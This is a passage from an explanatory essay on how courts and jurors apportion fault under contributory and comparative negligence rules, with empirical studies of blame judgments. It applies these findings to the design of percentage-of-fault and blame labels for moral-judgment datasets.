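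England's admiralty courts, which heard cases about ships, had a third method. From about 1700 they split the loss equally when both ships were at fault, and an 1815 decision confirmed this rule even when one ship was more at fault than the other. Converting the forum's shared-fault verdict to numbers without more information does the same thing, turning "both at fault" into 50–50. In 1911 Parliament replaced the equal split with division according to each ship's degree of fault, following an international convention signed the year before.

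For accidents on land, Parliament made the change in the *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*. A claim no longer fails because the claimant was partly at fault. Instead, the court reduces the damages by the amount it thinks "just and equitable" given the claimant's share in the responsibility. It must also record what the claimant would have received if not at fault, so that the loss and the reduction remain separate. According to Goudkamp (2015), the British rules have hardly changed since.

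### Hoffman and Li

American courts had tried comparing degrees of fault much earlier. In 1858, the Supreme Court of Illinois wrote in *Galena & Chicago Union Railroad v. Jacobs*, a case about someone run over by a locomotive, that the parties' "relative degrees of negligence" could be measured. But Illinois did not divide the loss. A slightly negligent claimant could recover everything from a grossly negligent defendant, so the result was still all or nothing.

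The Supreme Court of Florida's *Hoffman v. Jones* (1973) replaced the old bar with shares. A jury first decides whether both parties were negligent and whether the negligence of each was a legal cause of the injury. If so, the claimant receives the part of the loss that corresponds to the defendant's part of their combined negligence:

compensation = loss × defendant's negligence / (defendant's negligence + claimant's negligence)

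The same shares apply if the defendant also suffered a loss. Suppose Ben is 40 percent at fault, his injury cost $10,000, and the crash did $500 of damage to Ana's bicycle. Ana owes Ben 60 percent of his loss, or $6,000, and Ben owes Ana 40 percent of hers, or $200. The judge subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and Ana pays Ben $5,800. Under the old bar, neither would have recovered anything.

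Two years later, in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court of California considered the arguments on both sides in more detail. One night in 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles to reach a service station. A taxi came over the crest of a hill at about 30 miles per hour, entered the junction on a yellow light and hit the back of her car. The trial judge found that the taxi's speed was unsafe and that Li had turned when the taxi was dangerously close. Because Li had been negligent, she received no damages.

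The Supreme Court reversed this judgment. Its main reason was that when people pay because they were at fault, the extent of their fault should determine how much they pay. The old rule could free a very negligent defendant from liability because the victim had made a slight mistake.

The majority also drew on Prosser's answers to the usual defences of the old rule. He rejected the claim that the victim's negligence was the real cause of the injury, because when two careless drivers collide and injure a bystander, no court treats one driver's negligence as cancelling the other's. He also questioned whether the threat of losing compensation makes people careful. He doubted that speeding drivers think about future lawsuits, and pointed out that the rule might equally make defendants careless, since they could escape paying.

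Jury practice gave the majority another reason. If jurors were already reducing awards without permission, they did so haphazardly, and claimants with similar cases could get very different results. Lewis Powell, later a US Supreme Court justice, had drawn the opposite conclusion in 1957 and wanted to keep the strict rule as a check on jurors' tendency to favor claimants. The strict rule and jurors' leniency might balance out on average, but a claimant whose jurors followed the judge's instructions would still get nothing.

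### Objections to dividing fault

The defendants in *Li* argued that only the legislature could abolish the old bar, because California had written it into its Civil Code in 1872. The majority replied that the legislature had meant the code to summarize the law of the time while leaving judges free to develop it. Justice Clark, dissenting, thought a court had no good way to compare the many possible replacements and complained that the majority had considered only two.

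A more practical objection was that fault is hard to express as a percentage. The majority conceded that assigning percentages could be perplexing "in the face of hard facts", and that jurors might be tempted to return a quotient verdict, the average of the figures they each propose. It suggested giving juries guidelines and having them answer specific questions, such as whether each party was negligent, rather than announce only a final sum.

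The worry about quotient verdicts also applies to datasets, where annotators' answers are normally combined by averaging. If half of the annotators put Ben's share at 10 percent and the other half at 90, the average is 50, a figure that none of them chose. Keeping the individual answers avoids this problem, but each annotator still has the difficulty of choosing a figure. How consistently judges and jurors choose one is an empirical question, and the majority in *Li* had no evidence on it.

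Jurors may also struggle to judge Ana's share of the fault if the mechanic who last serviced the bicycle was careless too but isn't in court. The majority left this problem for later cases. An annotator who divides 100 percent between the two people in a story faces the same difficulty whenever a third person contributed.

### Pure and modified rules

Florida and California chose the pure form of comparative fault, which reduces compensation in proportion to the claimant's fault, however large that fault is. Most states use a modified form, which works the same way up to a threshold and then cuts off compensation. A "50 percent bar" excludes claimants who are at least half at fault. A "51 percent bar" generally excludes only those who are more than half at fault, so a claimant who is exactly half at fault still recovers half of the loss.

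With a loss of $10,000, Ben would receive the following.

| Ben's share of fault | Old bar | Pure rule | 50 percent bar | 51 percent bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $0 | $9,500 | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| 40% | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 60% | $0 | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |

The usual argument for a threshold is that people who are mostly responsible for an accident should not collect money from someone less responsible. In *Hoffman*, the Supreme Court of Florida answered with the example of a claimant who is 80 percent at fault and loses $20,000, and a defendant who is 20 percent at fault and unharmed. The defendant should pay $4,000, because his payment should depend on the damage he caused, not on his luck in escaping damage himself. This is convincing if the aim is to make people pay for their part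 of a loss. Someone who thinks compensation should also show who was more in the wrong has a reason to keep the threshold.

A threshold's main drawback is that a small difference in fault can decide whether a claimant recovers anything. If jurors put Ben's share at 51 percent instead of 49, his award falls by $200 under the pure rule but by $5,100 under either modified rule. The Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), calls this a "knife-edge problem". Before *Li*, it had led to numerous appeals in Wisconsin over whether a claimant's negligence was equal to the defendant's.

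A threshold has the same effect on an apportioned label. A dataset builder who collects percentages of fault and then marks everyone above 50 as "at fault" turns the shares back into a binary label. This also changes what "not at fault" means, because the label would now include someone with 40 percent of the fault for a serious accident.

### The rules in force in the United States

The table below shows each state's general rule for negligence. It follows *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a list by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, as updated in June 2026.

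| Rule | Jurisdictions |
| --- | --- |
| Pure comparative fault (10 states) | Alaska, Arizona, California, Kentucky, Mississippi, Missouri, New Mexico, New York, Rhode Island, Washington |
| 50 percent bar (10 states) | Arkansas, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Kansas, Maine, Nebraska, North Dakota, Tennessee, Utah |
| 51 percent bar (25 states) | Northeast: Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Vermont; South: Delaware, Florida, Louisiana, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Texas, West Virginia; Midwest: Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio, Wisconsin; West: Hawaii, Montana, Nevada, Oregon, Wyoming |
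| Slight/gross rule (1 state) | South Dakota |
| Old bar (4 states and the District of Columbia) | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia, District of Columbia |

South Dakota compares the parties' negligence only if the claimant's was slight and the defendant's was gross, as Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence in Personal Injury Lawsuits* explains. Otherwise, the claimant gets nothing. Critics object that nobody has defined "slight" and "gross" precisely.

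Some jurisdictions make exceptions to their general rule. Indiana keeps the old bar for claims against government bodies. In Michigan, claimants who are mostly at fault can still recover part of their financial losses but nothing for harms such as pain. Since 2016, the District of Columbia has applied a 51 percent bar to pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorized road users. That law concerns collisions, so it would probably not help Ben, who crashed on his own.

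Some states have recently moved away from the pure rule. Florida, which adopted it in *Hoffman*, abandoned it 50 years later for most negligence lawsuits filed after March 24, 2023. Claimants more than 50 percent at fault now recover nothing there, except in medical negligence cases. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB431* (2025) made a similar change for accidents from January 1, 2026. New York generally keeps the pure rule, but for lawsuits begun on or after May 26, 2026, it bars certain motor accident injury claims if the claimant was more at fault than the defendants.

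The exact wording can matter too. Louisiana law bars claimants who are 51 percent or more at fault, so a claimant at 50.5 percent would recover 49.5 percent of the loss in Louisiana and nothing in Florida. Louisiana judges must also tell jurors the rule's effect. Jurors who want a claimant to receive something might then choose 50 percent instead of 51, and the figure would partly reflect the result they wanted. Annotators could also adjust their answers this way if they know how the answers will be used.

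### What the share is meant to measure

The 1945 act does little to define what the percentages measure beyond the phrase "share in the responsibility". The High Court of Australia interpreted the same phrase in a Tasmanian law in *Pennington v Norris* (1956). On a misty night, soon after the pubs had closed, a car hit a man who was crossing the road without looking. The driver was doing about 30 miles per hour on a wet road, with a fogged windscreen and many people nearby. The trial judge could not say that either was more to blame and divided the responsibility 50–50. The High Court changed this to 80 percent for the driver and 20 percent for the pedestrian, which raised the pedestrian's award from about £4,589 to £7,343.

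The judges said they were comparing how far each person had departed from the care a reasonable person would take, not their "moral blameworthiness". The driver had endangered other people, but the pedestrian had endangered mainly himself, and the judges found it hard to morally blame someone for that. In *Li*, "fault" likewise means only negligence in the legal sense. Court percentages therefore can't be used as moral labels as they stand. A court could assign Ben 40 percent of the fault for riding too fast on an empty hill, while an annotator might see his riding as foolish but not morally wrong.

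British courts apportion responsibility by weighing blameworthiness and "causative potency", meaning how strongly each person's act contributed to the damage. Lord Reed explained this in the UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray*, according to a summary by the law firm Brachers. In that case, a driver who was going too fast and not looking properly hit a 13-year-old. The trial judge put the child's share of responsibility at 90 percent, the first appeal court at 70 and the Supreme Court at 50.

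Some dispute whether anyone can weigh causation and blameworthiness on one scale. One objection is that causation isn't a matter of degree. Suppose Ben would have avoided the accident entirely if he had ridden more slowly, or if Ana had warned him about the brake. It is then unclear what it would mean for one of them to have caused 40 percent of it. Van Dongen and Verdam quote a commentary on an 1865 case that made a similar objection to splitting damages, describing the negligent act and the injury as "one, entire, and indivisible".

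Even if causal strength comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much weight to give it relative to blame. Suppose jurors think Ben deserves 25 percent of the blame, because Ana knew about the brake, but made 75 percent of the causal contribution, because his speed caused most of the damage. Weighting the two equally makes his share 50 percent. Weighting blame twice as heavily makes it about 42 percent. In a state with a 50 percent bar, Ben would receive nothing in the first case and about $5,800 in the second, even though the jurors' view of what happened is the same in both.

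The comparison gets harder still when the two sides' conduct differs in kind. Some lawyers argue that courts should not weigh ordinary carelessness against deliberately taking a serious risk, because they are different kinds of fault. *Li* reports this view and the reply that courts can apportion all misconduct short of intentional harm, but leaves the question open. In a later case, the Supreme Court of California applied comparative principles to strict product liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect even if it took reasonable care. Comparing departures from reasonable care therefore does not work there.

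A court can consider causation and fault in sequence instead of weighing them together. In a 2005 English case summarized in LCCSA's *Tomkins v Royal Mail Group plc (2005)* (2006), the court first assessed how much each party had contributed causally. It then decided what division was fair, guided but not bound by that assessment. Only at this second stage could it consider how far the defendants had fallen short of reasonable care. This sequence makes the reasoning easier to follow, but the final step still depends on the judge's sense of fairness.

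That is probably acceptable in court, where the parties need a decision and can appeal against it. It is less satisfactory in a dataset. Two annotators may both give Ben 50 percent, one because his speed caused most of the damage and the other because he and Ana were equally careless. A model trained only on that figure would not learn that their reasons differed.

### Asking who was at fault before dividing

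Under *Hoffman*, a jury divides fault only after finding that both parties were negligent and that both contributed to the injury. If Ana could not have prevented the accident with due care, the jury has no fault to divide. These earlier findings therefore distinguish four situations that the payment alone does not.

| Who was at fault | Ben's payment under the old bar | Ben's payment under the pure rule | Does the jury divide fault? |
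| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only Ana | $10,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Both | $0 | Depends on his share | Yes |
| Only Ben | $0 | $0 | No |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | No |

Even under the pure rule, Ben receives nothing whether he alone was at fault or nobody was, so the difference appears only in the findings about each person.

A label that omits these findings cannot show that no one was at fault. Suppose the brake fails without warning while Ben is riding carefully, and annotators must divide 100 percent of the responsibility between him and Ana. Many would probably write 50–50, since neither did worse than the other. Two innocent people would then get the same label as two equally guilty ones. Asking whether each person was at fault before dividing responsibility prevents this.

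Shares also do not show how serious the fault was. Courts do not rate negligence from 0 to 10, but if they did, the formula in *Hoffman* would assign 50–50 shares to two trivial lapses rated 1 and also to two outrageous ones rated 9.

| Ben's level of fault | Ana's level of fault | Ben's share | Ben's payment under the pure rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | $5,000 |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | $5,000 |
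| 4 | 6 | 40% | $6,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | $2,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | $0 |
| 0 | 0 | No share | $0 |

Ben rides the same way in all three rows where his level is 4, but his share rises from 40 to 100 percent as Ana's fault shrinks. A model trained only on shares could learn to treat a moderate lapse as extremely serious whenever the other person behaved well.

Shares can be calculated from levels of fault if a 4 on the scale represents twice as much fault as a 2, but levels cannot be recovered from shares alone. Courts do not need levels to divide a loss, because compensation depends on the size of the loss and the parties' shares. American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation when conduct is bad enough to deserve punishment, and *Li* treats these as a separate matter. A moral label has no such second procedure to record how badly someone behaved.

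### A loss to divide

Legal shares add up to 100 percent because they divide a known loss. The 1945 act requires the court to establish the total damages, and the claimant bears whatever the defendant does not pay. If Ben's injury costs $10,000 and Ana pays $6,000, Ben bears the other $4,000.

Moral judgments usually involve no such sum. When a mother insults her daughter and the daughter later refuses to help her, as in one of the forum's stories, there may be no damages to divide. Ana's apology for forgetting the brake does not reduce the apology Ben owes for mistreating her bicycle. Legal practice doesn't show whether people think of moral blame as a fixed total, since courts would need percentages that add up to 100 either way.

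Courts also count only fault that contributed to the loss. If Ben lied afterwards about how fast he had been riding, the lie might damage his credibility but would not add to his share of the fault for the crash. A friend judging the whole episode could well blame him more for the lie than for his speed. If he had stopped safely at the bottom of the hill, he would have no injury to sue over, although he and Ana would have been just as careless.

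## How consistently judges and jurors divide fault

An apportioned label is useful only if different people would divide the same fault in roughly the same way. In *Jackson v Murray*, three courts divided it differently, putting a child's share at 90, then 70, then 50 percent. At dusk in January 2004, a 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on an unlit main road in Scotland and stepped out from behind it to cross. A car going about 50 miles per hour hit and severely injured her. The trial judge found that she had not checked properly for traffic, and that the driver should have slowed to between 30 and 40 miles per hour and watched for people crossing. Neither appeal court changed those findings.

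By the last appeal, the two sides had agreed that her claim was worth £2.25 million, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*. She would receive £225,000, £675,000 and £1,125,000 respectively under the three divisions.

The courts differed over how much weight to give the facts. The trial judge called the girl's crossing "reckless folly". The first appeal court thought she had been careless but not reckless, since she was only 13 and even adults find it hard to judge the speed of approaching headlights. It considered the driver seriously at fault, but still gave the girl the larger share of the blame. In the UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), Lord Reed found no satisfactory explanation for this division. He thought the driver's conduct was at least as blameworthy as the girl's and had contributed at least as much to her injuries.

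Lord Reed also explained why several divisions of fault can be legitimate and none can be shown to be correct. Courts cannot precisely measure the factors they have to weigh. They are also "not comparing like with like", because the driver broke a duty to someone else while the girl neglected her own safety.

For this reason, an appeal court should not replace a figure merely because it would have chosen another. It may change the figure if the earlier court made an identifiable error, such as calling conduct reckless when the facts did not support it, or if the figure lies outside the range of reasonable disagreement. Lord Reed paid particular attention to whether the parties were equally responsible or one was much more responsible than the other. He endorsed an earlier judge's remark that moving a claimant's share from 60 to 40 percent is a difference in kind, which is less apparent when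 the share moves from 40 to 20.

The court split three to two even under this tolerant test. The dissenting judges accepted the same legal principles but thought 70 percent was within the reasonable range.

The judgment discusses several earlier cases in which appeal courts changed the claimant's share.

| Case | Trial judge | On appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Stapley v Gypsum Mines* (1953) | 50% | 80% |
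| *National Coal Board v England* (1954) | 50% | 25% |
| *Kerry v Carter* (1969) | 20% | 67% |
| *Baker v Willoughby* (1970) | 25% | 50%, then 25% again |
| *Eagle v Chambers* (2003) | 60% | 40% |
| *Jackson v Murray* (2015) | 90% | 70%, then 50% |

These cases show how far experienced judges can differ, but they probably exaggerate the usual difference. People have little reason to appeal against a figure that seems fair, and appeal courts leave small disagreements alone.

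### Round figures in trial decisions

Trial decisions give a more typical picture. Goudkamp and Nolan (2016), in *Contributory Negligence in the Twenty-First Century*, collected every electronically available decision on contributory negligence from trial courts in England and Wales between 2000 and 2014, 368 claims in all. Judges found the claimant partly at fault in 221 of them (60 percent) and reduced the compensation by an average of 40.5 percent. The true average may be a little lower, because Goudkamp and Nolan knew about many of the decisions only from an appeal or a published summary, and those had larger reductions.

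Judges strongly preferred simple fractions. They chose one-half in 43 claims, one-quarter and one-third in 27 each, and one-fifth in 22. These four fractions made up 54 percent of all reductions. All but one of the reductions between 40 and 49 percent were exactly 40 percent. A judge who thinks a claimant is 45 percent responsible will probably write 40 or 50, so the last few points of a court's percentage carry little information.

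Rounding doesn't make judges inconsistent, though, because two judges who both write "one-third" agree, however coarse their scale. The published counts imply a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, which is roughly how far figures typically lie from their average. That spread includes real differences between claims, such as between a slightly careless cyclist and a drunk pedestrian. If judges respond to those differences at all, their disagreement about any single claim should usually be smaller than 20 points.

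The average reduction also varied with the type of claim. It was 31 percent for employees suing their employers, 42 percent for road accidents and 51 percent for people suing the occupier of a building or land. Goudkamp and Nolan think courts treat employees more sympathetically. But they had no separate measure of how badly each side had behaved, so the employees may instead have been less careless, or their employers more careless.

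Votruba (2020), in *Dividing Responsibility*, had participants without legal training read one story about a car accident and divide the responsibility among the defendant, the claimant and outside factors. The shares they gave the defendant varied widely, partly because some people tend to explain behavior by a person's character and others by the circumstances. Participants also preferred multiples of ten. Annotators would probably bring the same habits to the story of Ben and Ana, so one annotator's 70 might partly reflect how that person explains everyone's behavior.

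### Severity and double discounting

Mock-jury experiments can change one fact while keeping the rest of a case the same. Feigenson, Park and Salovey (1997), in *Effect of Blameworthiness and Outcome Severity on Attributions of Responsibility*, varied how blameworthy an accident victim was and how badly the victim was hurt. Participants generally gave victims more fault than the facts warranted. The victim's blameworthiness also affected their answers more when the injuries were severe. Under this pattern, the difference between Ben's share of the fault for riding slightly too fast and his share for racing downhill would be larger if he broke his back than if he scraped a knee.

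The effect of severity is the more convincing of the two results, because participants read about the same conduct and gave different answers depending on how it turned out. That comparison requires no correct share of fault. The researchers needed one to say that participants gave victims too much fault, and Lord Reed argues that no such figure exists.

Other experiments have found weaker effects of severity, or none. In one study of personal injury cases, severity influenced judgments of liability only through people's feelings about the two sides, and had no effect when participants could not award damages. Feigenson and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that feelings about the victim explained their results. In another set of experiments, people divided responsibility for product accidents among the manufacturer, the retailer and the user. Injury severity made no difference, but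 people assigned users 76 to 94 percent of the responsibility when the product carried a warning and 41 to 68 percent when it did not.

Nobes and colleagues (2023) also found only slight effects of outcome when 300 people judged someone who had killed a suspected intruder, who turned out to be either a burglar or a family friend. Participants' judgments of blame, wrongness and punishment depended substantially on how negligent they thought the killer had been. Annotators don't award damages, so severity may affect their labels less than it affects jurors' verdicts, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on this.

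People make a different error when they give two numbers that are supposed to be independent. Jurors are meant to work out the full loss as if the claimant had been blameless, then state the claimant's share of the fault, by which the court reduces the award. In two 1999 experiments with a mock medical malpractice case, participants set a lower figure for the loss when the patient had been partly negligent, so applying the percentage reduced the award a second time. College students and people called for jury duty responded alike. When the second experiment divided the damages into four parts, the extra reduction appeared only in damages for bodily harm.

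Suppose Ben's injury costs $10,000 and jurors put his share of the fault at 40 percent. He should receive $6,000. If they first lower the loss to $8,000 because he was careless, he receives $4,800, as though his share were 52 percent. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) describes an analysis of real awards in one jurisdiction that found the same pattern, with partly negligent claimants awarded less than innocent ones even before any reduction for their share of the fault.

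Some jurors may misunderstand the task. Greene (2021), in *Psychological issues in the civil trial*, notes that civil jurors generally have difficulty understanding and applying their instructions. Feigenson and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people settle on an overall award that seems fair instead of multiplying the loss by a percentage. A dataset could have the same problem if annotators rate both the harm to Ben and his share of fault. A poor opinion of his riding may also lower their harm rating, and the two fields would then partly record the same judgment.

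Diamond and Salerno conclude in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases* that juries usually use reasonable strategies to evaluate conflicting evidence, though these strategies occasionally mislead them.

### Keeping claimants below the cut-off

Jurors may also choose a percentage because of its consequences. Best and Donohue tested this with 823 real jury trials from 2001 and 2005 in which the jury decided the claimant's share of the negligence. They compared states that use the pure rule, which has no cut-off, to states with a 51 percent bar. Nearly all the states with the bar require or allow judges to tell jurors about it.

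| Claimant's share | States without a cut-off (388 trials) | States with a cut-off (435 trials) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Juries assign the claimant more than 50 percent of the fault about a third as often in states where doing so would leave the claimant with nothing as in states where it would not. Best and Donohue found a difference of 21.5 percentage points after adjusting for the type of claim, the parties and the state's population.

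Part of the gap must come from claimants who expected to lose and never went to trial. But if the cut-off had only removed those trials, the share of findings in every range up to 50 percent would have grown by the same proportion. Findings from 0 to 39 percent would then make up 59 percent of the total, and findings from 40 to 50 percent would make up 33 percent. The actual figures are 52 and 40 percent. The extra findings at or just below the cut-off are good evidence that some juries lowered the claimant's share of fault so that the claimant would not lose.

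This explanation does not easily account for Wisconsin. Its courts do not tell jurors about the cut-off, yet only one of its 28 juries assigned the claimant more than 50 percent of the fault. Best and Donohue suggest that the jurors may have known the rule anyway. Alternatively, claimants' choices about whether to go to trial may matter more than Best and Donohue allow.

In *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold from Civil Juries*, Leibman, Bennett and Fetter compared mock jurors who knew about the cut-off with mock jurors who didn't. They found weak evidence that the informed jurors gave claimants a smaller share of the fault. The informed jurors also tended to award less for the loss, which left the total paid about the same. Dataset builders can avoid the problem by not telling annotators that a share above 50 percent will become "at fault", and by applying any such threshold only after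 collecting the answers.

### Ratings compared with dollar awards

People agree much more on some moral scales than on others. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, a study of punitive damages by Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), people eligible for jury service read personal injury cases, judged how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, and set an award in dollars. They largely agreed about outrage and punishment, but their dollar awards were much more erratic, even after the researchers combined individual answers into simulated juries. The harm to the victim and the size of the defendant's firm also strongly affected the awards.

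Kahneman and colleagues attribute the erratic awards to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit. A rating scale has a top and a bottom, but jurors setting an award have no guide to how many dollars correspond to "severe". Suppose two jurors agree that one company behaved twice as badly as another. One awards $50,000 and $100,000, and the other awards $1 million and $2 million. The second juror's awards are 20 times as large even though their moral judgments match, and the average depends almost entirely on the second juror.

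So annotators should not judge what fine or payment an act deserves, or score blame in points without a maximum. A share of fault avoids this problem because it runs from 0 to 100 percent and has a clear midpoint, where the two people are equally responsible. But a bounded scale doesn't guarantee agreement, as the wide variation in Votruba's percentages shows.

The experiment on punitive damages supports rating one person's conduct more than it supports assigning shares of fault. An annotator who rates Ben's level of fault only has to judge how badly he rode. To set his share, the annotator must also judge Ana and compare her forgetting a warning with his riding too fast. Annotators would probably agree more on the level, though the experiment compared ratings with dollar awards, not with percentages of fault.

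### How many categories

Judges mostly use about a dozen values when they divide fault, and appeal courts attach most importance to whether the parties were equally responsible, so the evidence from courts does not support a scale with 101 values. How fine a scale can usefully be depends on how likely one annotator's answer is to fall in the same category as the group average. The figures below assume that answers follow a bell curve and that the average lies in the middle of its category.

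| Standard deviation of annotators' answers | 3 equal categories | 5 equal categories | 10 equal categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 90% | 68% | 38% |
| 20 points | 60% | 38% | 20% |

If annotators typically differ from their average by 20 points, one annotator's answer is unreliable even with only three categories. Similarly, raters of chatbot replies agreed more often with two verdicts than with five. When a project can afford only one or two annotators per story, the safest question about shares of blame is who was more at fault, with "about equal" as a third answer.

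Five categories are better if the project will average many answers. Sorting percentages into five bands, each 20 points wide, adds a rounding error of about 6 points (the width divided by the square root of 12). Combined with a spread of 20, this raises the total only to √(20² + 6²), or about 21. With three bands, the total would be about 22. Five bands also let annotators separate "somewhat more" from "much more", which matters in cases such as *Jackson*. Finer scales improve the average little and require a precision that judges seldom attempt.

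### How many annotators

When annotators answer independently, the uncertainty of their average falls with the square root of their number:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of annotators)

With 16 annotators and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is 20 / 4 = 5 points. About 95 percent of such averages would fall within 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 10 points, of the average that an unlimited number of similar annotators would give. The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption, chosen because it matches both the spread across the English decisions and, by coincidence, the standard deviation of the three figures in *Jackson*. The last column of the table adds a bias of 10 points that all the annotators share.

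| Annotators | Standard error | 95 percent margin | Typical error with a shared bias of 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0 | ±39 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 8.9 | ±18 | 13.4 |
| 16 | 5.0 | ±10 | 11.2 |
| 25 | 4.0 | ±8 | 10.8 |
| 62 | 2.5 | ±5 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | ±4 | 10.2 |

If five annotators put Ben's share of the blame at 60 percent on average, the margin of error runs from about 42 to 78 percent, so they haven't established whether he or Ana was more at fault. Sixteen annotators would be just about enough to establish that. The median story in Scruples has eight votes, and if those eight voters had given percentages instead, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way.

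The number of annotators needed depends heavily on how much their answers vary. For a margin of error of 10 points, 4 annotators are enough if the standard deviation is 10, but 35 are needed if it is 30. A project should therefore have a few dozen people label the same small set of stories first, measure how much their answers differ, and then decide how many annotators to use for the rest.

More annotators reduce random error, because high figures offset low ones, but they don't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose a severe injury leads annotators to put Ben's share 10 points too high on average. The typical error in the last column combines this bias with the standard error, as √(10² + standard error²), so it can't fall below 10. With 100 annotators, the reported margin would be only 4 points either way and would probably exclude the intended answer.

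Recruiting different kinds of people helps only if their leanings differ. It would probably balance Votruba's two ways of explaining behavior, but not a reaction to severe injuries that nearly everyone has. Statistics also cannot establish that this reaction is a bias. Someone who thinks Ben's fault depends only on how he rode will want to remove the effect of his injury from the label, while someone who thinks outcomes affect blame will want to keep it.

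## Experiments on what blame responds to, compared with wrongness

Whether Ben's injury should affect a label depends partly on which moral judgment the annotators are making. How the ride ended hardly matters if they are judging whether he should have ridden so fast, but it matters a good deal more if they are judging how much blame he deserves for the crash. Psychologists have measured this difference by changing one fact at a time in a story and asking separate groups of people different questions about the story.

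### Four kinds of moral judgment

Malle sorts the moral judgments that psychologists study into four kinds: wrongness judgments, blame judgments, evaluations (quick reactions that something is good or bad), and norm judgments (about what is permitted, required or forbidden).

| Judgment | Usual object | Information used | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Anything | Behavior, outcome | "It's bad that Ben got hurt" |
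| Norm judgment | An intentional act, usually before it happens | The act | "You may not race down that hill" |
| Wrongness | An intentional act, afterwards | The act and the person's mental states | "It was wrong of Ana to hide the fault" |
| Blame | A person, for something intended or unintended | Outcome, causation, intention, other mental states, whether the person could and should have prevented it | "Ana deserves some blame for forgetting the brake" |

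Malle acknowledges that some of this scheme is speculative, but an experiment on runaway trains suggests that even judgments of permissibility and wrongness can differ. In one group, 65 percent of participants said that someone may divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35 percent of a second group should have called the diversion morally wrong, but 49 percent did. An acceptability label may therefore depend on whether annotators are asked what someone may do or whether what they did was wrong.

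### Jenny and the hot metal

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested how wrongness and blame differ. Volunteers on a website read stories that independently varied whether a person believed an act would cause harm, whether the person wanted the harm, and whether it happened. This gave eight versions of each story.

In one story, Jenny has to weld pieces of metal together with a partner in a sculpture class. She thinks either that the heat will travel down the metal and burn her partner's hand, or that nobody will be injured. She either wants to burn her partner or only wants to join the metal. Her partner then either gets burned or happens to let go in time.

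A separate group of 160 people answered each question on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each fact explained, averaged over eight stories.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How wrong was the behavior? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
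| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These percentages make the effect of the outcome on blame look smaller than it was, because variation grows with the square of a difference. After taking square roots, harm raised blame about two-thirds as much as belief did (√22 / √50 = 0.66). Harm raised wrongness only about a fifth as much as belief did (√3 / √62 = 0.22).

Cushman gives the average ratings only as a graph, but the three effects mostly added up, so we can estimate from the percentages where each version falls. In the next table, 0 is the mildest rating among the eight versions and 100 is the harshest. The table uses Jenny's story as the illustration, but the figures are averages over all eight stories.

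| Does Jenny expect a burn? | Does she want one? | Does it happen? | Wrongness | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 88 | 69 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 68 | 77 |
| Yes | No | No | 55 | 46 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 45 | 54 |
| No | Yes | No | 32 | 23 |
| No | No | Yes | 12 | 31 |
| No | No | No | 0 | 0 |

Some versions rank differently on wrongness than on blame. Participants rate Jenny's behavior as more wrong when she tries to burn her partner and fails than when she causes a burn she expected but didn't want, yet they blame her more in the second case. In the last two rows, Jenny neither intends nor expects harm, so a binary label would probably mark both as acceptable, while a blame label would separate the accident from the version in which no harm occurs.

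The outcome affected punishment ratings about as much as it affected blame. This is a good answer to the objection that "blame" can just mean "cause", as when people blame rain for a cancelled picnic, because people don't punish something merely for being a cause.

Other researchers have found less separation between wrongness and blame. O'Hara and colleagues (2010) got very similar ratings whether they asked if a violation was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. That is weak evidence against Cushman, whose average ratings for wrongness and blame did not differ significantly either, though different facts affected each rating. Kneer and Machery (2019) present a stronger challenge, because they compared lucky and unlucky versions of the same conduct and found similar, modest differences for wrongness and blame. Malle suspects that using rating scales about finished acts, as these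 studies did, encourages people to treat the questions alike. The size of the gap is uncertain, so dataset builders should measure it with their own wording.

### Harm from another source

Cushman also ran a version in which the partner lets go of Jenny's metal, picks up a different hot piece and is burned by that. Participants blamed Jenny markedly less in this version than when nobody got hurt. Whether she caused the burn explained 56 percent of the variation in blame but only 6 percent of the variation in wrongness.

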